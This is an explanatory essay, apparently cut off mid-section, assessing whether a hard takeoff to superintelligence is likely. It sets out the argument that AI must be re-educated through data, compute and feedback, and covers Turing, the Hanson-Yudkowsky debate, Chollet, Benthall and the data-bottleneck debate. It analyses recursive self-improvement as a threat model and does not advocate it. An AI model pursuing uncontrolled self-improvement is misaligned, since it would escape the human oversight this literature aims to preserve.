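# Why a hard takeoff of AI is thought unlikely, and which assumptions that judgement rests on

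## What is a hard takeoff, and why would an AI's education make it unlikely?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, which most authors call superintelligence. A hard takeoff lasts minutes to days, too short for anyone to react. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether one could happen. One reason for doubt, the education argument, is that capable AI systems learned their abilities, and learning requires material, time, and someone or something to assess the attempts. If a system cannot become much more capable without another round of learning, its rise must take some minimum time, however clever it already is.

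### The speeds of takeoff

A "hard" takeoff is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "fast" one. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the source of the usual scale. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A takeoff of several weeks falls between fast and moderate.

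Other authors use different start and end points for takeoff, so their figures can't be compared directly with his. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff by world economic output. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, which counts as a slow takeoff. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be unprecedented.

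In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he also applies the same thresholds to AI research alone. By that measure, he gives about a 10% chance of a takeoff in under one year, 30% in under three years and 70% in under ten. He separately estimates the time from AGI (here, AI that could readily do every cognitive task) to superintelligence, which is the closest his work comes to Bostrom's question. His best guess is less than a year, unless people choose to go slower.

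Most of the recent argument is about takeoffs that last about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) gives a median of about one year, with wide error margins, for the step from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. (Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced the model behind that number.) The scenario debated in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a piece of journalism, is also an explosion "in under a year". People call a one-year takeoff fast, but it is more than a hundred times slower than a three-day takeoff, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

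The difference also affects how well people could prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff would be visible early, so people could test systems somewhat below human level and bring governments in. In a sudden takeoff, every safety measure would have to exist before the system did, and nobody could learn from a failed attempt. Eleven months would leave a little time for testing and learning, while three days would be too short.

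### The loop that could make it fast

The mechanism behind most fast takeoff scenarios goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could "design even better machines", which could do the same, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Good also expected the machine to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and he compared its instruction to a child's.

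Good's reasoning leaves open how long one turn of the loop takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the loop, calls this length the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease. It depends on what the AI improves. Developing a successor to the light-based process that prints the finest chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, takes months, and improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds.

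Bostrom put the same loop as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom models the speed of a takeoff as optimization power, the effort that goes into making the system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Past a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimization power grows as the system does. He expected recalcitrance to stay flat or fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The education argument is about recalcitrance. A very capable machine may easily come up with ideas for a better machine but still take a long time to turn one of them into a machine that knows its job.

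### How a present-day model learns

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, a program takes a stretch of text from the internet, a book or a code library and compares the model's prediction with the word that actually comes next. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct word, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.7 for 50%. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. The weights come to encode grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning because these improve the predictions.

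Bostrom listed reading as a possible source of sudden gains, since a smart AI might get through the whole internet quickly. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that a machine would already have read most of the internet by the time it reached human level. The objection has proved correct, because language models now read much of the internet during pretraining.

After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts each task many times and a grader scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a proof or software, the grader can be a program that checks the answer, whose score is called a verifiable reward. For a legal brief or a business plan, the grader is a person or a second model trained on people's judgements. Companies build simulated settings for this practice, called environments.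 Transformer likens them to videogames: the model acts, the environment responds, and the model earns points. A training run is the whole computation, from the first data to the finished weights.

Models also learn within a conversation. A user can explain an unfamiliar notation or paste in three worked examples, and the model will often use them correctly within seconds. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model loses what it learned once the text is no longer in its context, unless someone has saved it in a file for later use.

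All this involves two things that are easy to run together. The learning algorithm is the procedure: how to measure error, how to shift the weights, in what order to present the material. The trained model is what comes out at the end. In symbols,

*M* = *A*(*D*, *F*, *C*)

where the algorithm *A* takes data *D*, feedback *F* and computation *C* and returns a model *M*. Suppose a very capable system invents a better algorithm, *A*′, in an afternoon. Nothing more capable exists that evening. *A*′ is a few files of code that know no chemistry and no law, and somebody still has to run it on data, with feedback, on chips, to obtain *M*′.

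Both sides can use this distinction. Those whom Transformer calls optimists, including Davidson, accept that legal skills do not turn into medical ones. But they expect AI to find a learning algorithm as efficient as the human one, which would let it learn each new field from only a little material. Sample efficiency is the term for how little data or experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the system built by Waymo, a self-driving car company, needed many orders of magnitude more driving. A large enough gain in sample efficiency would shrink *D* and perhaps *F* and *C*. It would shorten the AI's education without eliminating it, and much of the dispute is about how short that education could become.

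### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the education argument runs as follows.

1. Data. A more capable system needs teaching material that is slow to gather or make.
2. Training time and compute. Turning that material into ability takes long computations on scarce chips.
3. Feedback. Learning needs verdicts on attempts, and many of those verdicts arrive at the world's pace.
4. No shortcut. A system cannot become much more capable without passing through 1 to 3 again.

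Going from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level takes at least as long as the educations involved, so a hard takeoff is unlikely.

Data, computation and feedback correspond to the three inputs *D*, *C* and *F*, and any of them could be the slowest. A turn of the loop cannot end before its slowest part does. If new material takes two months to assemble, the training computation takes one month, and the necessary trials take three, the turn lasts at least three months when the parts run in parallel and six when each has to wait for the one before. If machines could write their own textbooks, the material might be ready in days, but the parallel turn would still last at least three months because of the trials.

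Feedback is probably the least familiar of these. A software test takes seconds, while a drug trial takes years no matter who designed the drug. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) therefore argues that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff through new physical technology has to explain how the necessary tests could finish quickly. A takeoff through software alone requires less explanation, since an AI can get better at writing code without waiting for laboratory tests.

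The judgement rests more on the no-shortcut premise than on any other. If that premise fails, scarce data, slow chips and long trials won't matter, because the system can get around them. It might edit its existing weights directly, write itself a better scaffold, or run in more copies at higher speed, which increases what the copies can do together without teaching any of them anything. Forethought doubts that the very short loops lead far by themselves. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve somewhat, but the gains should soon run out if the model itself doesn't change.

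### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the four premises can still disagree about what follows, because "unlikely" may attach to claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that no takeoff will happen in days. It is true if the rise from human level to far beyond it includes even one full education, and that education takes a month. It would still be true if training became ten times faster than it is now, as long as training still took weeks.

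Ruling out a takeoff within a year is harder, because the number of turns matters as well as their length. Two turns of seven months would take more than a year, while ten turns of one month would fit within it. Anyone who rules out such a takeoff therefore needs to estimate how much a system gains per turn, which is harder than estimating the length of a training run.

The strongest claim is that progress will not accelerate at all, even when AI systems do the research. This is true only if, in every round of research, the obstacles grow at least as fast as the systems' ability to overcome them.

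According to Transformer, the two camps disagree more about when the transformation will happen than about whether it will. One expects it to begin within months of AI taking over its own research, while the other allows five years, twenty, or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, describes a "persistent bottleneck" position. Its holders think a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research and development from superintelligence, because improvements in algorithms meet diminishing returns or because hardware, data or theoretical insight limits progress. Data is only one of these possible causes of delay, so someone could hold the position without believing the education argument.

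### Delaying and stopping

An obstacle can make every turn of the loop longer and still leave an explosion intact. Some arithmetic shows how.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the pattern in 1985 in a toy model, which Forethought retells. If the researchers are AIs running on computers, each doubling of computing speed also doubles how fast they work, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

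In a gentler case, the first turn of the loop lasts 12 months and each later turn lasts two thirds as long as the one before, so the turns last 12 months, 8, 5.3 and so on. Together they take 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months. If education makes every turn 1.5 times as long, the turns last 18 months, 12, 8 and so on, and the total rises to 54 months. Each turn is still two thirds as long as the last, so the explosion still happens, but 18 months later.

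Now suppose the obstacle grows with each turn. It doesn't affect the first turn, but it makes the second 1.5 times as long, the third 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as long, and so on. The second turn then takes 8 × 1.5 = 12 months, and the third takes 5.3 × 2.25 ≈ 12 months. Every turn takes a year, so progress no longer accelerates.

| Length in months | No obstacle | Every turn 1.5 times as long | Obstacle grows by 1.5 each turn |
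|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Turn 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Turn 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 12 |
| Turn 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 12 |
| First ten turns together | 35.4 | 53.1 | 120 |
| All turns, without end | 36 | 54 | no limit |

An obstacle delays an intelligence explosion if it lengthens every round of self-improvement by the same factor, and stops it if successive rounds no longer get shorter. Much of the evidence about data, chips and experiments shows only that some part of the process is slow today. To tell whether that part would delay an explosion or stop it, we need to know whether, as AI systems improve, it would still lengthen each round by the same factor.

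A takeoff is timed from the point when AI reaches human level, which may come late in the table's series, so the takeoff could still be hard even if the whole series takes 36 months. If AI reaches human level after the tenth turn, all the remaining turns together take 19 days, or 28 days if every turn is 1.5 times as long. If AI reaches it after the fifteenth, they take two and a half days, or just under four with the longer turns. A constant delay therefore postpones a hard takeoff but never rules it out.

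A minimum length for each turn would rule out a hard takeoff, and Forethought considers such a minimum particularly likely. If the minimum is one month, the first seven turns in the example are unaffected because they are longer than that, and each turn from the eighth onwards takes a month. The acceleration then ends after almost three years.

Even then, "stop" describes only the length of the turns, not how much each one achieves. Forethought shows that growth can keep speeding up with turns of equal length if each turn gains more than the last. Three one-year turns that each double a system's ability multiply it by 8, while three that double, triple and then quadruple it multiply it by 24. Steady growth may also be very fast. If each turn takes one month, the shortest possible, and doubles ability, then ability rises about 4,000-fold in a year. That rules out a takeoff in days but may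 well allow one within the year.

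## Who has argued that a mind must be taught gradually, and what was the reply?

The claim that a machine needs an education is older than Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Alan Turing made it in 1948 in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He observed that people realise their intelligence only if they receive a suitable education, and he looked into teaching machines in a similar way. Turing thought education was the quick way to get an intelligent machine, but later authors made the need for it part of a case against a sudden takeoff.

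### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set out the plan of teaching a machine gradually. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well at his imitation game, now called the Turing test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate might write the whole thing by hand in fifty years if they discarded nothing (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹), but he wanted a faster method.

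Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so programmers would have to write only the mechanism. As a first approximation, he expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. Parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he saw this as a margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere and did not suggest that it would shorten the teaching.

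Turing also expected that it would take several attempts to find a good child machine. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. He likened this to evolution but hoped it would go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that fixes it. In the notation *M* = *A*(*D*, *F*, *C*), Turing's experimenter is searching for a better *A*, and has to teach each candidate at least a little to find out how good it is.

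Turing identified one limit on the speed of teaching. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, each one gives the pupil at most one bit of information. A pupil would need at least about 470 of these signals to learn a hundred random letters, because each letter is one of 26 and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7. A teacher who can use language can state the letters directly. Turing therefore wanted to teach the machine through language as well, and expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. Present-day models learn in both ways, from text in pretraining and from rewards in reinforcement learning.

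These arguments concern the first intelligent machine, and leave open whether its successor would need an equally long education. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, called education essential in practice for producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. He had considered a runaway process in his 1950 paper, where he compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance from each neutron dies away, while in a large enough pile it grows until the pile is destroyed. He thought most human minds are "subcritical" and produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but did not answer.

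### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Fifty-eight years later the same image appeared in a dispute between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued in late 2008, along with some later material. Yudkowsky expected an AI to pull far ahead of everything else within "weeks or hours", a range that includes a hard takeoff but also slower ones.

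Hanson thought ability consists mostly of many details that somebody has to get right. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and then using those tools to build better ones still. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had been able to see a modern demonstration. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson compared minds to cities, which no planner can make vastly better with one theory because too many of their parts depend on each other.

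He also defended Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleagues wrote common-sense knowledge into a machine by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier work that AI systems learn slowly because they know little. He thought researchers overrated architecture (how a system works) and neglected content (what it knows). If Lenat was right, even a brilliant redesign would improve an AI little until someone had also supplied the knowledge it lacked.

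Yudkowsky emphasised the mind's architecture. He argued that people underestimate the machinery that does their thinking because they can't observe it, and that knowledge programmed into a machine without such machinery does nothing. His evidence was human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet humans can do things far beyond any chimpanzee. *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. Yudkowsky inferred that the search for better brain designs had met no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level, even though natural selection works without insight.

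This is good evidence that a modest change in a learner can lead to a large change in what it eventually achieves, but not much evidence about how long that takes. By Yudkowsky's own account, human brains have stayed roughly constant over the last ten thousand years, while farming, science and industry all developed in that time. The better brain let people accumulate knowledge, and this took thousands of years. An AI could read that knowledge instead of rediscovering it, which would shorten its education enormously, but only for what people have already written down.

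Yudkowsky's argument about the whole process rested on feedback. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends each payment, the bond has paid 10*t* dollars after *t* years. If the owner uses every payment to buy more bonds, the value of the investment, *y*, grows exponentially, following d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *m* is the interest rate. Until now, he wrote, thinkers have improved their knowledge and tools but have not been able to redesign their own brains. An AI that finds a better algorithm for storing memories can install it in itself and use it to look for the next improvement.

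Yudkowsky accepted that a self-improvement loop can stop without exploding. A compiler, which translates programs into efficient machine code, can process its own code and become perhaps 50% faster, but then never improve again. Like Turing, he compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 others on average, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 generations, and if it leads to 0.9994, the number halves in about the same span. Yudkowsky thought AI would end up above the threshold of one, but this can't be shown from evolution, because natural selection never rewrote itself.

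Hanson restated his case in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). He said the brain appears to consist of many modules with different structures, and a single task may involve many of them, so improving one helps the whole only a little. If a task spends equal time in each of twenty modules, making one of them ten times as fast saves 4.5% of the total time. He proposed ordinary software as the benchmark. Few single insights in half a century have improved all software at once, and he saw no specific reason to expect AI to be different.

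Open Philanthropy's staff agreed that a few insights probably wouldn't directly improve performance in many areas, but found it more plausible that a few could let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in them. The finished system might be as complicated as Hanson believed, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced that complexity. In the twenty-module example, the insight would speed up the process that builds all twenty modules.

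Language models have since shown that Open Philanthropy was right about part of this. Hanson had expected machines that could use Cyc to arrive well before machines that could use ordinary writing, but the opposite happened. Cyc never became generally intelligent, while pretraining on ordinary text produced systems with considerable knowledge of almost every subject, without anyone entering it item by item. Lenat was right that content matters, since pretraining takes so much text, but he was wrong about how to supply it. In Hanson's favour, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the sum of a great many small improvements, although a much larger training computation also contributed.

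If progress needs thousands of small insights, then so does every turn of the loop, including those that AI systems carry out themselves. But a turn could still be short, because thousands of AI copies might find those insights quickly. Hanson accepted something close to this. He told Open Philanthropy that a large enough community of AIs, able to diversify and share what they learn, could perhaps advance faster through something like cultural evolution, and he did not find a massive jump in growth rates implausible in principle. He considered it very unlikely that a single AI would cause such a jump, since rivals can usually copy an innovation or trade for its benefits. Someone could accept this objection to one project taking over the world and still expect a very fast takeoff across many projects.

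### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, came closer to arguing that a mind must be taught gradually in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet denied that any intelligence is general. The human kind is specialised in being human, he wrote, and a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive a few days. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any regularity, where the past is no guide to the future, and nobody lives in one. Where there are regularities, a general method can do almost as well as a specialised one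 after a little experience. His example was Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails,

P(next toss is heads) = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before the first toss the rule gives 1/2, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a predictor with that number built in does better at first, but after 200 tosses the general rule's estimate will typically be within about three percentage points of it. The general rule has to learn from those tosses, but unlike the specialised predictor, it can also learn the bias of any other coin.

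Chollet also pointed to children who grow up without human culture. He acknowledged that the evidence is scarce, but such children apparently don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language when they return to society. Yudkowsky compared this to eyesight. The brain's visual areas need light in childhood to develop properly, but light was always present during human evolution, so there was no selection pressure to develop without it. Children always had other people around them too. A child's dependence on culture therefore doesn't show how much information the culture supplies, or whether engineers could supply it in another way. This is a fair reply, but present-day models still get an education in human culture, although receiving it as files is faster than growing up.

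The most important reply was about how much experience a mind needs. Yudkowsky accepted that a general learner needs some before it can solve a specific problem, but denied that it needs a lot, or that an AI would need three decades to master an octopus's body when three days might be enough. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, had just overtaken the best human players in three days. Chollet gave no figure to answer this, and the education argument needs one. Even three days would matter for a hard takeoff, since only two such educations fit into a week, but they would hardly matter for a takeoff within a year.

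Chollet's essay also discussed exceptional people. If the brain were the deciding factor, he argued, people with extraordinarily high IQs would have extraordinary power over their circumstances, and they don't. A gifted person ten thousand years ago, with no writing and few intellectual challenges, would have had little chance to use the gift. Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little for this to show anything. If an ability requires ten genetic parts and half the population carries each, only about one person in a thousand has all ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024), too few for natural selection to build on. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal among humans, so even the most gifted people are a poor guide to what a differently built mind could do. Chollet's reasoning would also have led someone who studied only the cleverest chimpanzees to conclude that nobody would ever walk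 on the moon.

These exchanges are mostly about what a single system can do and what it needs to get started, but Chollet's claims about science apply to every round of improvement. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In the essay he added that scientific progress has been roughly linear, and that as knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields. If AI faced the same problem, each generation would take longer to educate than the last, which could stop an intelligence explosion rather than just delay it.

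Yudkowsky objected that every new human has to learn from scratch, while a computer can copy what another computer knows. This defeats the comparison with scientists' training, since a company can train one model and run a million copies. But the objection doesn't explain how to get a better model, because the builders of a redesigned successor may still have to teach it from the start.

He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially for centuries because people find ways around bottlenecks. That refutes the claim that all self-improving systems progress linearly. It isn't evidence for an explosion, though, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time and an explosion requires shrinking ones. He broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, but blamed human bureaucracies for it, and he did not expect these to hamper a single unified AI.

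Yudkowsky suggested that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the experiments would hold them back. Even then, a year's progress would take about a week. The figure of 50 is a guess, but a critic who relies on bottlenecks has to argue for a much lower one.

### Benthall's limit on self-modification

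Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, tried to find a limit that would hold for any self-improving system. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, began with Bostrom's fraction, optimization power over recalcitrance. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, α*I* the effort it puts into improving itself, and β the effort of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

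d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance might rise with intelligence too, for instance because a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each further one. If it rises linearly,

d*I*/d*t* = (α₁*I* + β₁) / (α₂*I* + β₂)

As *I* becomes large, the right-hand side approaches the constant α₁/α₂, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year, however much effort the system puts in. It is hard to say which equation is closer to the truth because, as Benthall remarked, Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities.

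He therefore turned to an ability that can be defined exactly, prediction. Getting more intelligent in any field includes getting better at predicting what happens in it, so if prediction is hard to improve, intelligence is too. Benthall modelled the predictor with Bayes' rule,

P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) P(*H*) / P(*D*)

where P(*H*), the prior, is the probability of a hypothesis before the data *D* come in, and P(*H*|*D*) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and both are equally likely at the outset. After three heads in a row, the probability that it is biased is 0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.5³), or about 77%. A system that has calculated this correctly can rewrite its own code as often as it likes, and the right answer will still be 77% until someone tosses the coin again.

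Benthall listed four things that such a predictor could improve, with a limit for each. The table's last column adds how far a real system might be from that limit.

| What could improve | Benthall's limit | Room for a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Perfect use of Bayes' rule | Possibly large, since real systems only approximate the rule |
| Speed of the calculation | Whatever the hardware allows | Large if the present software is inefficient |
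| Prior | No intelligent change without data | Some, since designers can test starting assumptions on data they already have |
| Data | No upper limit, but the system has to get them from outside | Depends on the environment |

The argument proves only that a system that already applies Bayes' rule perfectly, as fast as its hardware permits, cannot predict better by rewriting itself, and needs new data or better chips. This is true almost by definition. It rules out an intelligence explosion only if the starting system is already close to those limits, and human-level AI need not be. If its software uses 1% of what the hardware could do, it can become a hundred times faster before it reaches the limit. Yudkowsky called this kind of mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and illustrated it with a supernova, whose heat is finite but still dangerous.

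An ideal Bayesian reasoner also differs from any real one because it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Real mathematicians and programs do not, so they can learn a great deal by calculation alone. Someone who finds a proof, for example, can correctly predict that no counterexample will turn up, without having made a new observation. In mathematics and much of programming, a system may therefore improve a lot before it runs short of data. In medicine or business it may run short much sooner, because calculation cannot replace knowing how patients or customers responded.

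Benthall himself did not consider the argument decisive. No later system can exceed his limits with the same data and chips, but the limits don't show how fast a system could approach them. He thought performance depends critically on data, but he listed the difficulty of improving it as "unknown" because it varies with the environment from which the system has to collect the data.

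## Would each smarter system need more data than people can supply?

Benthall left open how hard it is for a self-improving system to get more data. Tom Davidson takes up that question in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He looks for data shortages that could stop AI progress from accelerating, and concludes that the ones he finds would only slow it down. His critics reply that much of what a system would have to learn has never been recorded.

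### Kinds of shortage

Davidson distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. A company that lacks quantity needs more of the same kind of data, such as extra coding exercises of the same difficulty. If it lacks quality, it needs data that teach the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's worked solution instead of a student's. It lacks coverage if its data don't show a skill at all. For example, finished financial models don't show how an analyst builds them.

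He also divides future progress into three phases. Companies first scale up their systems until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion may follow, in which AI systems improve algorithms and data while the stock of chips hardly changes. AI then learns the rest of the economy's work. The table gives his assessment of each shortage in each phase.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
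|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining | Possibly serious, since few records show good research judgement |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | New techniques have no human literature |
| Learning other work | Small if AI learns as efficiently as people | Small for the same reason | Companies must collect records of many jobs |

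The shortages in the first phase are the easiest to observe. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that human expertise limits the work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Only specialists in attacking AI systems can write good tasks for this, and few are available to hire. He said that trying to go too fast would "just produce slop". *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a similar account from Mechanize, another builder of environments, where one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure.

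Delays of this kind postpone human-level AI. They slow the takeoff itself only if they continue after AI reaches human level, and by then a company may be able to run copies of software that does the scarce expert's work.

### How much data models need compared with people

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. Forethought estimates that models train on 100,000 to a million times as much data as a person takes in.

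The gap remains after pretraining. According to Patel, each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

Some of these comparisons are unfair to machines. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that a learner driver has almost two decades of other experience, while an untrained network has none. It cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a platform game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. Players finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than twenty for the altered version. The post also describes EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of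 its environment and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, it reached a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, where 1 is the human baseline. It still did badly in some games that require long exploration before any reward.

Patel considers some explanations that would make the gap less important. One is that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining. He replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes. Another is that children also learn from sight and touch, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent without much of that input.

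The remaining explanation is that brains are larger than models, and larger models need less data. The "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, shows how far this can go. It describes a model's prediction error as

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that no amount of either removes. Because the two other terms add up, extra weights can only compensate for missing data up to a point. For a model that splits its computation optimally between size and data, an unlimited increase in *N* lets *D* fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β) at the same error. With the published exponents, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten. Size alone would therefore close about one of the five or six orders of magnitude, if the law holds that far beyond the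 models to which researchers fitted it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a fairer test in the comments on the LessWrong post. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos, then get 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no existing algorithm could learn to drive like a person this way, since building such a system would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author partly disagreed, and gave a 60% chance that a far larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than 30 hours.

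Few experiments give people and models the same lessons. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) did, using videos that taught the same opening in different ways. Both the AI agents and the people improved as they saw more videos, but the people often needed only one good video. The human comparison was too small to give a reliable ratio of how much data each needs, but like the other evidence, it suggests that people need less.

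### Software progress without more data

Davidson argues that a software intelligence explosion doesn't need more data. Forecasts of such an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means reaching the same capability with less computation and data. Researchers need to run more experiments, but they can use the same data in each.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He adds that most of this fall may come from better data, which makes the trend risky to extrapolate.

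*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on Patel's website, tried to separate the effects of better data and better model designs. The researchers trained small models on different combinations of publicly known designs and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computation needed for the same test score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The ratio may be different for frontier models, because the largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ operations and the tests were fairly easy. Small models have little capacity and probably gain more from careful selection of text, and some design improvements help only at larger scale. Still, the AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar view of frontier work from experience, and wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*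 (2025) that better data dwarfs most recent algorithmic improvements.

Most of the text collections in the experiment were selections from the same crawl of the web. Selection can't keep producing gains forever, because people aren't writing another web's worth of text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that automated researchers could test many selections quickly by training models on each. That would speed up progress towards the best possible selection, but it wouldn't improve the text on the web. Davidson is probably right that the quantity of data won't stop an explosion, but his argument then depends on where better data will come from.

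### Beyond the best human work

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can readily get from experts or from things people have built. An example is a leading researcher's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment. Until now, companies have improved their data by moving towards this ceiling, filtering out bad text and paying for better examples. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for instance, reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour to build financial models.

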